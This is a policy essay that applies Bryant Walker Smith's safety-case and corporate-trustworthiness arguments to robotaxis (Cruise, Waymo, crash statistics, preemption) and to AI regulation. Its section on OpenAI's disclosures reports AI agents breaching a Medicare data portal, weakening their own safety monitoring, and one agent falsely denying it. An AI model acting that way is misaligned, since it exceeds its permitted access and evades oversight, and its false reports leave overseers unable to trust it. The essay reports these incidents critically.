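Large numbers are also reliable only if they come from an honest source. *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (Smith, 2018) examined Tesla's claim that its Autopilot driver assistance had reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA had calculated that figure from data that both it and Tesla kept from the public. The figure counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it compared cars before and after Tesla installed the steering feature, whether or not drivers were using it. Smith calculated that if drivers used Autopilot for half their miles,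 it would have to prevent 80 percent of these crashes while it was on to achieve that reduction. But about a fifth of the vehicles in reported crashes are hit from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent, so it would have had to prevent essentially every other kind of crash. A more ordinary explanation was that some of the reduction came from other safety features Tesla had added at around the same time, such as automatic emergency braking.

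This may be a better argument for Smith's proxy than the mileage calculation is, because a regulator who prefers statistics to judgments of character still has to ask who collected the statistics and what they left out.

### What a trustworthy company does

Smith develops the idea in *The Trustworthy Company*, an article forthcoming in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and he outlined it for the senators. Before deployment, a trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it thinks this is reasonably safe and why the public can believe it. It sells only what it believes to be safe. Once the product is in use, the company keeps users' expectations realistic and supervises the product for its whole life. After a failure, it explains what went wrong, makes up for the harm and reduces the risk of a repeat. It also explains the broader lessons it has learned, which is probably the hardest part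 because, in Smith's words, "one unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks".

Smith uses airbags as an example of companies behaving well. The first airbags suited men of average size but endangered children and lighter adults. Smith points out that responsible carmakers designed a second generation that was safer for everyone, rather than insisting that an airbag was still safer than no airbag.

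Regulators may find it easier to use the idea's opposite, a list of ways a company can betray the public. In his 2019 slides, Smith tells them to look for early breaches of trust: making hyperbolic claims, misrepresenting evidence, failing to update a technology, exploiting the litigation process and forcing victims into confidential settlements. Forced arbitration now belongs on the list too. Officials will usually find it easier to show that a company misrepresented its evidence than to show that it has good character.

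The product's name may give the earliest evidence, since a company chooses it before any customer drives the car. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators that the term fits only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. He argues that Tesla is part of that consensus, yet it sells "Full Self-Driving" to people who still have to watch the road. The company hopes the system will eventually drive by itself, but a driver who takes the name literally may stop watching while using today's version. Smith also treats the name as evidence about the company. In 2019 he asked why, if people can't trust Tesla when it calls a system "full self driving", they should trust it when it calls the system safe.

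His article is about cars, but AI companies could face the same question if they advertise an agent that works on its own while their terms of service tell customers to check everything it does.

### "A marriage, not a wedding"

A company can behave well until its vehicle is approved and badly afterwards, so Smith told the senators that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding". The wedding stands for a one-time test, certification or approval. Vehicles stay on the road for decades, and they can outlast the federal standards they had to meet and even the companies that built them.

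Smith would hold a company to its promises through a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Two New Year's resolutions for developers of automated vehicles*, Smith (2016) called for a public version in which the developer explains how it defines reasonable safety, how it will satisfy itself that its system is reasonably safe, and how it will keep doing so over the system's lifetime. If the system is too immature for the developer to answer these questions, he thought that was also worth telling the public.

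The industry has taken up the general idea. Francesca Favaro, who leads the team that manages Waymo's safety case, connects that document both to the vehicle's safety and to whether the company has done "sufficient due diligence" before putting the vehicle on public roads (Favaro, 2023). Her approach covers the company as well as the car, much as Smith would like.

Smith (2026) asks for more in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, where he describes a credible safety case as a living document that is "clearly supported, robustly interrogated, and routinely updated". To interrogate it competently, he wants federal agencies to hire "hackers" in the broad sense, meaning people who can take a system apart, question its assumptions, notice what is missing and ask whether the conclusions follow. The company has to revise its argument when the software or the evidence changes. He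 also expects the company to plan realistically for disasters and attacks in the document.

Congress could easily write a law that requires manufacturers to show only that a vehicle is safe when new. Smith warned that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would require manufacturers to develop safety cases, could be read this way, and he asked what would happen after a year or after ten.

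His testimony doesn't extend the living safety case to chatbots, but it seems at least as necessary for them. When a developer updates a model it hosts, last month's safety case may no longer describe the model in use.

### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the vehicle misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

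Cruise quickly gave regulators and some journalists a video showing that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first. The video neither showed nor mentioned that Cruise's car then dragged her. Cruise later commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Smith (2024) discusses in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. The firm found that Cruise had specifically decided not to correct its first public statement, and that its vice president for communications had said the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith calls the result a lie by omission. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

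Cruise heavily redacted the technical part of the published investigation, hiding even the number of cameras its cars used. Smith could see why competitors might want some of the details, but he thought hiding more looked bad for a company already in trouble for withholding information.

Smith separates the machine's failure from the company's. The automated driving system plainly failed, which concerned him, but the company's attempt to conceal the failure outraged him. He was also outraged by the driver who fled and by a country that tolerates tens of thousands of road deaths a year.

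Cruise clearly fails his test, but it is weaker evidence that the test gives early warning, because the company lied after the crash. A regulator asking about Cruise's integrity that September would have needed to find an earlier breach, and Smith does not identify one in his post.

Waymo is harder to judge. After its robotaxis added to gridlock during a power outage in part of San Francisco in December 2025, Smith asked the company to explain what had happened and why, including what it didn't yet know, and how it would prevent similar incidents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also speculated that the vehicles might have lost contact with their remote staff or rejected every course the staff could suggest, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly.

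On December 23 the company published an explanation closest to the last of these. It had designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. The vehicles got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses.

Smith credited Waymo with explaining itself publicly and saying what it was changing. But he objected to phrases such as "an event of this magnitude" for an outage in one part of one city, where only a couple of thousand automated vehicles were operating. An earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse. The federal advisory committee he vice-chaired had already warned a year earlier about automated vehicles at broken signals during a power cut.

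Waymo does fairly well at admitting failures but less well at anticipating them. He faulted it for not learning enough from Cruise, a competitor. After the Cruise crash, he assumed that every company would make sure its vehicles could detect something underneath them. Waymo robotaxis then killed a cat and later a dog in circumstances that suggested Waymo had not done so.

### OpenAI's disclosures

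Smith testified before most of OpenAI's recent incidents, so applying his test to them extends his argument and is not his own judgment. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In publishing them, OpenAI was much more candid than Cruise. The disclosures let outsiders look for patterns, which they need to do if one unforeseen failure is to help them foresee others.

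The company does worse on promptness. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Smith asks companies to mitigate harm "promptly, fully, and publicly", and a government can't protect a system if it doesn't know the system has been breached. A lot depends on when OpenAI itself found out. If it knew all summer, the delay looks like concealment. If it didn't know, it was supervising its agents poorly, which is a failure of competence more than honesty.

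On October 20 OpenAI described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Smith wants companies to say what they don't know, so the admission counts in OpenAI's favor. But honesty is a limited basis for judging a developer, because a regulator could fully believe the admission and still not know whether the next agent will behave.

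### Can a company fake it?

Companies can hire people to make them sound candid. Diamantis (2019), a law professor at the University of Iowa who writes about corporate character, addresses the objection that character traits are easy to fake. The engineering professor Philip Koopman illustrated the problem in a slide deck, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which lists the safety pages of four robotaxi companies (Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Cruise) under the slogan "Safety is our #1 priority".

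Smith's partial answer is that regulators should ignore a company's slogans and watch what it does. When Cruise promised to "rebuild" public trust, he complained that the phrase confused perception with behavior, since "there is a difference between being trusted and being trustworthy". Some of what he asks for is also hard to fake, because a company that publishes its failures helps its rivals and the people suing it, and one that gives up forced arbitration has to face juries. But conduct takes time to observe. A new company has little record to examine, and an established one may behave well until telling the truth would seriously hurt it. Smith's testimony and slides don't solve that problem.

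Other critics of the industry would rely less on character. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that companies have "significant incentives" to cut corners on safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* argues that the public should not accept the industry's appeals for trust, and that companies might start to earn trust by complying with engineering standards. An inspector can check compliance without deciding whether anyone at the company is sincere. One of these standards, SAE J3018, would apply to test vehicles whatever level of automation their makers claim. The paper also suggests replacing SAE J3016, which contains the levels of automation that Smith coauthored.

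Trustworthiness is also hard to score. Some people rank developers by how often their test cars hand control back to a human. In an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Where Are the Self-Driving Cars?*, Smith called such comparisons "worse than meaningless", because a company could improve its rate by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. A trust score could be similarly misleading. If regulators counted published incidents against a company, OpenAI's 19 cases would make it look worse than a competitor that had published nothing.

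Smith prefers questions to scores. He has published a list of questions for reporters and others to use when a developer makes an announcement, and he thinks regulators can "ask better questions" even if they won't have all the answers. Good questions can expose a weak safety case, but they don't establish when an official should refuse permission. Two reasonable officials could read Waymo's account of the outage and disagree about whether the company should expand.

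An official who may reject a company for lacking integrity could abuse that discretion to punish one that has annoyed the government. Smith seems aware of this danger, since he has said that people should ask whether they trust the regulators as well as the companies. His advice to target breaches of trust would narrow the official's discretion, because a court can review whether a company filed a false report. But regulators would often have to wait for a breach before acting.

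The hardest case for Smith is an honest company that builds something dangerous. His claim that a technology is "only as safe as" the company behind it sets an upper limit on safety, so it gives a reason to worry about an untrustworthy company's product without showing that a trustworthy company's product is safe. Even if Cruise had been scrupulously honest, its software might have misread the collision, and the pedestrian would have suffered the same injuries.

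Smith would reply that a company can still act responsibly after its technology fails, and that outsiders who question its safety case may catch what its engineers missed. This answer is reasonable for robotaxis, whose failures are usually small enough to learn from, but poor for an AI system whose first serious failure could also be its worst, and Smith does not offer another. The developer of such a system might write a careful safety case and sincerely believe it, but still be wrong. A regulator would need to test the model itself before release, however much it trusted the developer.

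## How should a new technology be compared with the present, and who decides?

A regulator who has tested a machine and questioned its developer still needs something to compare the results with. Smith uses the status quo, in which a hundred people die on the roads each day, so delaying a safer kind of driving means more deaths. Crashes also cost the country some $340 billion a year, according to a federal estimate Smith gave the senators, plus about $1 trillion in lost quality of life.

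But Smith also expects the replacement to bring new problems. People first welcomed cars as cleaner than horses. Smith told the Senate committee that a horse drops about 25 pounds of manure a day, and a car emits about 25 pounds of carbon dioxide. The equal weights don't show which is worse, because manure fouled the street where it fell, whereas carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for centuries. Smith hopes that new problems will be less bad "in aggregate", which is hard to check when the old and new harms have no common scale.

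He also points to a third option, improving the present. Driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia. Over 15 years in which American road deaths rose, other wealthy countries cut theirs without large robotaxi fleets. Smith thinks Americans are dying because the country is careless about road safety generally, not because it is careful about automated driving. If he is right, automation is only one of several ways to save those lives, and ordinary reforms could save some of them sooner.

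### Who has to prove what?

In his 2023 slides, Smith raises the burden of proof but does not say who should bear it. The choice matters most when the evidence is uncertain. If developers must prove that a new system is safe, uncertainty keeps it off the road, and deaths from conventional driving continue. If regulators must instead prove that it is dangerous, developers can deploy it despite the uncertainty, and the public bears the risk.

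American vehicle law mostly puts the burden on the regulator. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets federal standards and sells it without waiting for approval. European countries typically require approval first.

Smith came closest to an answer in a 2015 book chapter about regulating automated driving. He argued that regulation "cannot be nonexistent", because an agency that sets no safety requirements leaves judges and juries to set them after somebody is hurt. He also thought people were biased toward the present. Many ordinary road deaths appear only in local obituaries, but he expected a single death in an automated vehicle to make national front pages. The chapter proposes eight strategies, in four pairs.

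One pair of Smith's proposals would ensure compensation for injured people. Wider public insurance would help them without requiring them to win a lawsuit, and private insurers could charge more for riskier vehicles. At the time, California required ordinary drivers to carry only $15,000 of insurance for injury to one person, but required companies testing automated vehicles to carry $5 million. Smith wanted higher requirements for everyone. He also insisted that any limit on lawsuits come with more insurance.

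Another pair of proposals would force companies to share information. A company that blames the law for holding it back would have to name the law and support the complaint with data. It would also have to publish its safety case. The agency and the public would comment, the company would respond, and the agency would decide whether the case was reasonable. Only then could the company certify and sell its product. The burden would fall on the developer, but it would need to give a reasonable argument, not proof of perfect safety. That seems a fair compromise when proof in advance is so hard to get.

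Smith would also simplify the problem. Companies should be able to update or retire old systems so that early mistakes do not stay on the road for decades. Regulators might also accept some failures in extreme situations, because designing for those situations can create other dangers. A car programmed to accelerate out of a freeway pileup, for example, might also speed up in a closed construction zone. Smith warns that accepting such failures shifts risk onto the people they injure. Extending this idea to an AI system would also be dangerous if the system's rarest failures could be its worst.

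The last pair would raise standards for conventional driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb three meters from a car's path. Walking at 1.4 meters per second, she reaches it in about 2.1 seconds. A human driver who takes one second to react has 1.1 seconds left to brake. At a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the driver can stop in time only if the car is going about 13 miles an hour or less. A hypothetical automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 meters per second squared could safely travel at about 25 miles an hour. If that is a reasonable speed for the automated car, the human should be driving much more slowly.

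Smith paired this with a thought experiment in which carmakers pay for every crash involving their cars, whether or not the car was defective. Carmakers might then install alcohol locks and speed regulators, train their customers, or replace human driving with software. Some might stop selling cars. Smith did not expect any legislature to try such a rule.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore took the reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and judged which of the remaining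 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene.

Only 22 percent of the crashes passed that test. They included 64 by Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles in four cities. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries. It was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and was 4 percent higher in Austin, though on a small sample.

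The sorting involved some judgment, but unreported crashes would tend to make human drivers look safer than they are. A bigger limitation is that the result covers only one company. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that this limits studies of them to operators that publish theirs. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to count but could not calculate Cruise's crash rate.

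Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its figures for crashes with any reported injury show how much the human benchmark matters:

| City | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
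| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's cars did slightly worse in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their improvement over human drivers looks much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Waymo builds the benchmark from local police data, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These choices are sensible, and outsiders can download the data and check them.

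A stricter benchmark does not always change the result of a comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than those for the stricter benchmark, people driving the newest cars.

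### Which humans would a robotaxi replace?

In July 2026 a transportation program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that Waymo was comparing its robotaxis with the wrong human drivers. Robotaxis in New York would replace professional drivers, whose record Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put at 14 times safer than the average New York driver's. Compared with those professionals, Waymo had 67 percent fewer crashes with injuries, but its rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times theirs.

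That ratio came from three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 in New York's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) reports in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of the three, a human driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio of 1.5 falls to 1, although a fair recount would also have to exclude crashes in which the taxi drivers were blameless. Three crashes are also so few that, even if New York's figure were exact, they would be statistically compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

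The researchers then retracted the safety analysis. They cited discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The revised report page, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's early record as "encouraging" but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers.

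That request is reasonable despite the retraction. Waymo's benchmark is suitable for judging whether its cars drive more safely than the average car around them. A city deciding whether to license robotaxis also needs to know what they would replace, and Waymo says there is no adequate public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes.

A robotaxi ride may replace a trip that was not made by car. In his 2025 keynote, Smith observed that American cars replaced walking, cycling, trains and trolleys as well as horses. A New Yorker who gives up the subway for a robotaxi might face more danger even if the robotaxi drives better than every taxi driver in the city. Robotaxis may also drive more miles to carry passengers the same distance. The New York researchers estimated that Waymo's cars travel 1.71 miles for each mile a passenger rides, against 1.49 for the city's ride-hailing cars. A crash rate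 per mile leaves out the harm from those extra miles.

### Two other lessons from the same cars

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier argue for lighter AI regulation because of the harm caused by delay. They note that Congress failed to pass two automated-vehicle bills introduced in 2017, and that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths but think that earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They expect many of today's state AI proposals to repeat the mistake by treating the status quo as safe.

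Smith would agree that the status quo is dangerous, but passing those failed bills would probably have saved far fewer lives than the number of road deaths suggests. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020 and did not reach a million driverless miles until 2023. Even over the 271 million miles it had driven by June 2026, average American driving would kill about three people. A national law might have helped companies expand faster, but it could not have given them a mature system in 2018. Thierer and Frazier also want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to govern policy, but in 2017 there were hardly any such results from cars without human drivers.

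Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2023. She argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, which are harder to find because they are hidden in the code. She also warned that AI fails in unpredictable ways, lacks judgment under uncertainty, needs constant maintenance and can disrupt the systems around it. She wanted agencies to set operating limits and issue permits, but opposed a ban or even a pause.

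Some of her account is now out of date. She described language models as guessing the next word without understanding or judgment, but later models can do more than that description suggests. She also reported that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with a human benchmark of 169.

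Cummings's warnings about maintenance and wider disruption have held up better. She described 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote staff and blocked traffic, more than two years before Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco power outage. Each side also generalizes from the company that supports its case. Thierer and Frazier say that automated vehicles are far safer than human drivers, but the best evidence is about Waymo, and many of Cummings's examples come from Cruise.

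### What should AI be compared with?

Smith himself extends the status quo argument to AI. He told the senators that AI was bringing "a new set of enormous social experiments" and that nobody should pretend the present is acceptable. In the keynote, he said that people who fear a biased, unpredictable and uncontrollable AI overlook that humans are all three.

Smith does not explain how to compare a new technology with the present. The crash studies can do so because they measure exposure in miles, count harms that the police already record, and have a large population of humans driving on the same streets to compare against. Evaluators of a general chatbot have no ready-made equivalents. Someone who asks it about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. The chatbot could be worse than the doctor but much better than nothing, so its developer could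 choose the baseline that makes it look good.

Regulators can still compare AI with current practice in narrow uses. A hospital could give the same scans to an AI system and to its radiologists, then count each one's mistakes. But good results with scans would be little evidence of how well the same model would advise a suicidal teenager, and nobody can add up its effects across all the tasks people give it.

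Other harms do not occur at present, so a new technology cannot reduce them. If a model let an amateur build a weapon that no amateur could build before, the baseline for that harm would be zero. Smith's call to recognize what is novel in AI suggests treating such a case differently. Withholding the model could also do harm, since its other uses might save lives, but "better than the status quo" would no longer work as a standard. The developer should have the burden of proof for such harms, because a regulator who has to prove danger may be unable to do so until the harm has happened.

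### Washington, the states and the cities

Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state or local law. Congress can also use preemption to stop states from making certain rules. Smith told the senators that preempting state law on automated driving would be "at best premature and at worst dangerously counterproductive".

He doubts that it would even produce certainty. Congress wrote into the 1966 vehicle safety act that a manufacturer could still be liable for a product that met federal standards. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a crash victim's claim over a missing airbag, because the standards had let carmakers choose between an airbag and an automatic seatbelt. It later allowed a claim over a missing lap-and-shoulder belt, although the standards had let carmakers choose a lap-only belt.

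Smith expects similar trouble from the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. He listed a dozen questions about its preemption language, including which companies would count as manufacturers and whether a state could require an automated driving company to hold the equivalent of a driving license. Under one provision, states could not prohibit a manufacturer from offering an automated vehicle for sale, but another provision would preserve state laws relating to sales.

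Smith also argues that local control relieves social pressure. Rapid change can make people feel that they have lost control, and the power to restrict automated vehicles gives a community an outlet. He would advise residents against a ban and tell them to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving", a line he has used in some form since about 2015, when Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* quoted it. But he wants them to have the option of a ban, because it lets him have that conversation with them. He thinks the industry could survive a few places like Mackinac Island, a Michigan resort that bans most motor vehicles.

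The valve is a plausible idea, but Smith offers little evidence for it. In New York, automated taxis remain illegal mainly because of concern about drivers' jobs, according to City Journal. The ban may prevent conflict, but if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, some New Yorkers are being injured in crashes that robotaxis would have avoided. A supporter of the technology can also favor state regulation without letting every city block it. At a discussion reported by Harvard Law School, Andrew Miller preferred state regulation to both federal and municipal control. Another speaker, Mark Fagan, said a proposed requirement for safety drivers would effectively "kill the industry" in Boston.

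Thierer and Frazier argue for one national rule on AI. With more than 1,500 proposals pending across the country, they fear that developers will face dozens of conflicting sets of rules. They would bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. This argument is stronger for AI than for cars, because a city can keep robotaxis off its streets, but a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. One strict state could therefore in effect set policy for the whole country. Smith's steam valve may also work less well for AI, since a town that rejects a model will still feel many of its effects.

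A need for national rules does not justify removing state rules before national ones exist. The R Street article does not set out a federal safety standard for the development it would stop states from regulating. On cars, Smith replied that "great leaders lead" and "don't just order others to stop working". He also challenges the comparison with China, which Thierer and Frazier praise for its coherent national policy. He told the senators that Chinese law requires a company to negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver.

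In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This is closer to what Smith asked for. A month earlier, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Smith wants first responders to have some manual way to move a stranded vehicle, and he warned that the SELF DRIVE Act could stop states from requiring one. In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states are writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and litigation.

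Congress has a parallel dispute about AI in general. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The time limit partly addresses the fear of freezing the law, but three years is a long time in AI. As of December 2026, Congress also has little time left to act. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the SELF DRIVE Act, has to start again.

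Smith's objections are about automated driving, and he does not say in his testimony whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. His test of whether the federal government is doing the work itself would still be sensible to apply to those laws.

### Centralization and power

Smith wrote in his 2023 slides on generative AI that "centralization may be more significant than automation". He illustrated the claim with a picture from an article about pasteurizing milk and did not explain the choice. A plausible reading is that a central dairy can spread one farm's contamination across a city, but can also make everyone's milk safe by heating it in one place.

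Millions of human drivers decide separately how fast to go and whether to stop for someone at the curb. An automated driving company can make these decisions for its whole fleet, so it can correct or introduce a dangerous habit in every vehicle. Smith worries that this power could pass to a few companies and to "the governments whose favor those companies are courting". Companies already let governments obtain information that would otherwise require a warrant. Automated driving companies say they do not automatically comply with such requests, but Smith objects that this protection should be a matter of public policy, not company policy.

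Crash rates don't measure how much power a company gains over travel. If a city replaced all its drivers with one company's robotaxis, deaths could fall by 80 percent, but the company could decide who travels, where and at what price. Similarly, an AI model could give better advice than most professionals but leave one developer deciding what millions of people hear. In his slides, Smith calls power "the key question" and lists companies, governments, individuals, animals and other collectives as those who might hold it or lack it. His opposition to preemption is a partial answer, since without preemption states and towns would keep some of that power.
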